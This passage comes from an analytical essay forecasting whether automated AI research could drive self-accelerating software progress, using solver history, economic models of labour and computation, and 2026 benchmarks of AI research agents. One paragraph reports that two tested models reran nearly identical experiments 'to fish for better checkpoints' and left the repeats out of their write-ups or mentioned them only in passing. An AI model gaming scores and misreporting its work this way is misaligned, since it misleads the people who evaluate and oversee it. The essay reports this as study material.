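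Each adjustment is large compared with the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the result depends heavily on the starting value. The same proportional adjustments would turn Stockfish's 0.83 into about 0.7 and a SAT estimate of 1.8 into about 1.5. This calculation is crude because some of the adjustments are specific to machine learning, but it shows that the choice of field can determine whether the answer is above or below the threshold.

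Forethought also lets r fall by a constant amount with each doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. Starting at 1.2, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit, measured in doublings. The median distance to the limit is 11 factors of ten, so progress would accelerate until software had improved about 70-fold, then slow down. Together with an initial speedup of 2 to 32 times, this gives a chance of about 60 percent that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten.

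The distance to the limit is the least well-supported number. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ operations, four orders of magnitude more than the estimated 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. It then adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain and admits that this part is largely guesswork.

The LP record also doesn't fit a steady decline in r. LP solvers hardly improved from 2004 to 2015 and then sped up again, partly thanks to a method that suited GPUs. If AI software progresses the same way, automated research could stall far from any limit and resume when a new method arrives.

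### Epoch AI's case for dependence on hardware

Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates. One explanation is that larger machines let researchers explore more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient. If so, an estimate of r from a period of fast hardware growth overstates what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI still thinks growth would probably accelerate if AI automated research while the stock of computation also grew, because software progress wouldn't have to sustain the feedback loop alone.

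The solver record gives this argument some support, because PDHG and one SAT solver's preprocessing helped only on newer hardware. But CPLEX became ten times faster in 1998 through ideas that 1980s computers could already run. LP solvers also improved slowly for years while processors kept getting faster, so faster machines are not sufficient for progress.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on language models can support either side. By their figures, the new methods would have helped a developer limited to small training runs fairly little, but would have greatly helped one who already had large amounts of computation in 2012, even without further hardware growth. A scaling law can't show whether anyone would have invented the Transformer without the steady growth in hardware that made it worth trying.

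### The computation bottleneck

A related objection is that automation could supply a million researchers, but if testing each idea requires a training run, they would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let L be research labour and K computation for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. A standard formula for the combined research input is

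F = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = √(LK). Now multiply labour while K stays at 1:

| Research labour | F if σ = 0.5 | F if σ = 1 | F if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

With σ = 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the research input, so the loop fades whatever the value of r. With σ = 1, more labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate computation's weight at about two-thirds, which divides r by three when σ = 1. All their estimates of r for AI then fall below 1.

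Forethought also assumes that σ is 1, but it lowers r only from 4 to 3 to reflect the lack of new computation. Dividing r by three instead would reduce its final estimate from 1.2 to about 0.5, so this adjustment accounts for much of the disagreement.

Forethought defends the small reduction by arguing that the most informative experiments are about as large as the best models' training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so labs can't run many more of them than before, yet software has still improved. The argument is good for methods that have to work at full scale, but weaker for the small experiments used to choose which methods to scale up, because researchers can now run many more of those.

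The other reply comes from researchers' own estimates. In interviews for the forecast *AI 2027*, researchers expected to progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computation. In the example above, the same cut slows research by 68 percent if σ is 1 and by 82 percent if σ is 0.5. The interviews suggest that computation matters less than the example assumes. A separate survey asked five researchers what would happen if 30 AI systems replaced each person, all thinking 30 times as fast. They expected overall AI progress to become about 5 times as fast, with answers from 2 to 20.

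These are opinions from small groups about conditions nobody has experienced, and losing 90% of computing power is very different from gaining 900 times as much labour. Whitfill and Wu used data from real companies, but their results were inconclusive.

Ho and Whitfill think the Jones law itself may fail. Economists designed it for economies in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year. It has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computation budgets and comparing how much they discover. They concede that the most informative versions would need as much computation as a leading company's training run.

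### What solvers can test

Solver experiments need little computation, so a shortage of it seems rarely to have been the developers' main obstacle. The solver record therefore provides little evidence on whether limited computation would slow automated AI research. It is better evidence on whether researchers run out of ideas when experiments need little computation.

In LP, improvements became harder to find, but slowly enough that r could still be above 1. The record for compilers is less encouraging. Their developers can also test changes easily, but adding researchers would not remove the requirement that a compiler preserve a program's behavior. AI software has no such requirement, so MIP and LP are better guides than compilers.

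The 1998 CPLEX release, which used up a backlog of published theory, may be the closest parallel to the first effects of automation. AI agents that can read and implement everything in the literature could use up the backlog in any field that has one. The SATLUTION project, whose gains came mostly in the early rounds, looks like a small example. A fast start to automated research would therefore be weak evidence that r is above 1, since a backlog can be used only once.

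SATLUTION also suggests that once models do the programming, computation can become the main expense in a field where it used to be minor. Most of its budget went on processor time, even though SAT tests are cheap to run and need no GPUs.

This makes solvers well suited to the experiment that Ho and Whitfill want. A university could give different numbers of AI agents different amounts of processor time and measure the algorithmic speedup on secret problems. The results would give separate estimates of the value of labour and computation, though only for solvers.

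### AI agents as researchers in 2026

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could find a new training method on their own. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. It compared their results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

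On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15 percent. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs so that luck would raise their scores, which Fable 5 described as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up omitted the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

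Two newer models had probably seen the human paper during training but still fell short of its result. The difficulty therefore lay in carrying out the idea as well as thinking of it. The test used only one paper, so another could have given a very different percentage.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a narrower ability to choose experiments and interpret the results. In eight machine learning tasks, the tested model described experiments and a fixed coding agent ran them on one H100 GPU, with a limit of 40 GPU-hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, and the model was compared with the best expert attempt on each task. If that expert needed 20 hours to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

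Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. This is the most direct reply to the bottleneck argument so far, because a researcher who needs half as many GPU-hours to reach a good result effectively has twice as much computation. But the models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

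Automation also changed how the cost was split between labour and computation. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average and Opus 5.5's cost $282. GPU time cost at most $100 in either case, which is about 1 percent of the expert's total and as much as a third of Opus 5.5's.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas and found none with a component missing from the literature. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the tasks may have been too short for invention. The models' advantage may also depend on clear feedback. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

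A longer contest gave similar results. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun scored by the number of training steps. The starting program needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Without internet access, Fable 5 reached 2,726 in almost nine days, which closed 82 percent of the gap. The next best model, Opus 5, closed 54 percent.

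No run produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, but the better ones were more careful about noise and retested old ideas whenever the rest of the program changed. Both habits are useful in a field where components interact, as they do in MIP solvers. The models were refining a program that already included Muon, a deeper idea invented by humans. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Muon cut training time in the original speedrun by 21 percent in 2024.

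Agents have done worse when nobody gives them a score to improve. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two trials in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In November, *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 proposals by language models with what researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models matched people on broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. But agreement with human researchers is an imperfect standard, because a good proposal may be one that nobody else pursued.

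AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so none of this shows that models can't invent. But a proof needs no training runs and a computer can check it, so success in mathematics may arrive well before success in machine learning research. The tests also become outdated quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

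*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. It puts the current figure at about 9 percent and rising, based on the reported effects of coding agents.

That figure leaves out better choice of experiments. In TasteVal, the compute multiplier has recently doubled every 4.6 points, so each point is equivalent to about 15 percent more computation for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that when this gain is included, a fully automated laboratory would pass the threshold for most plausible values of the other inputs. If a third of research spending still went to people, the laboratory would pass only for the more favourable values, and not at all once experiments took more than about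 30 percent of the budget. The calculation assumes that the gains on one GPU carry over to research on thousands of them, which nobody has tested.
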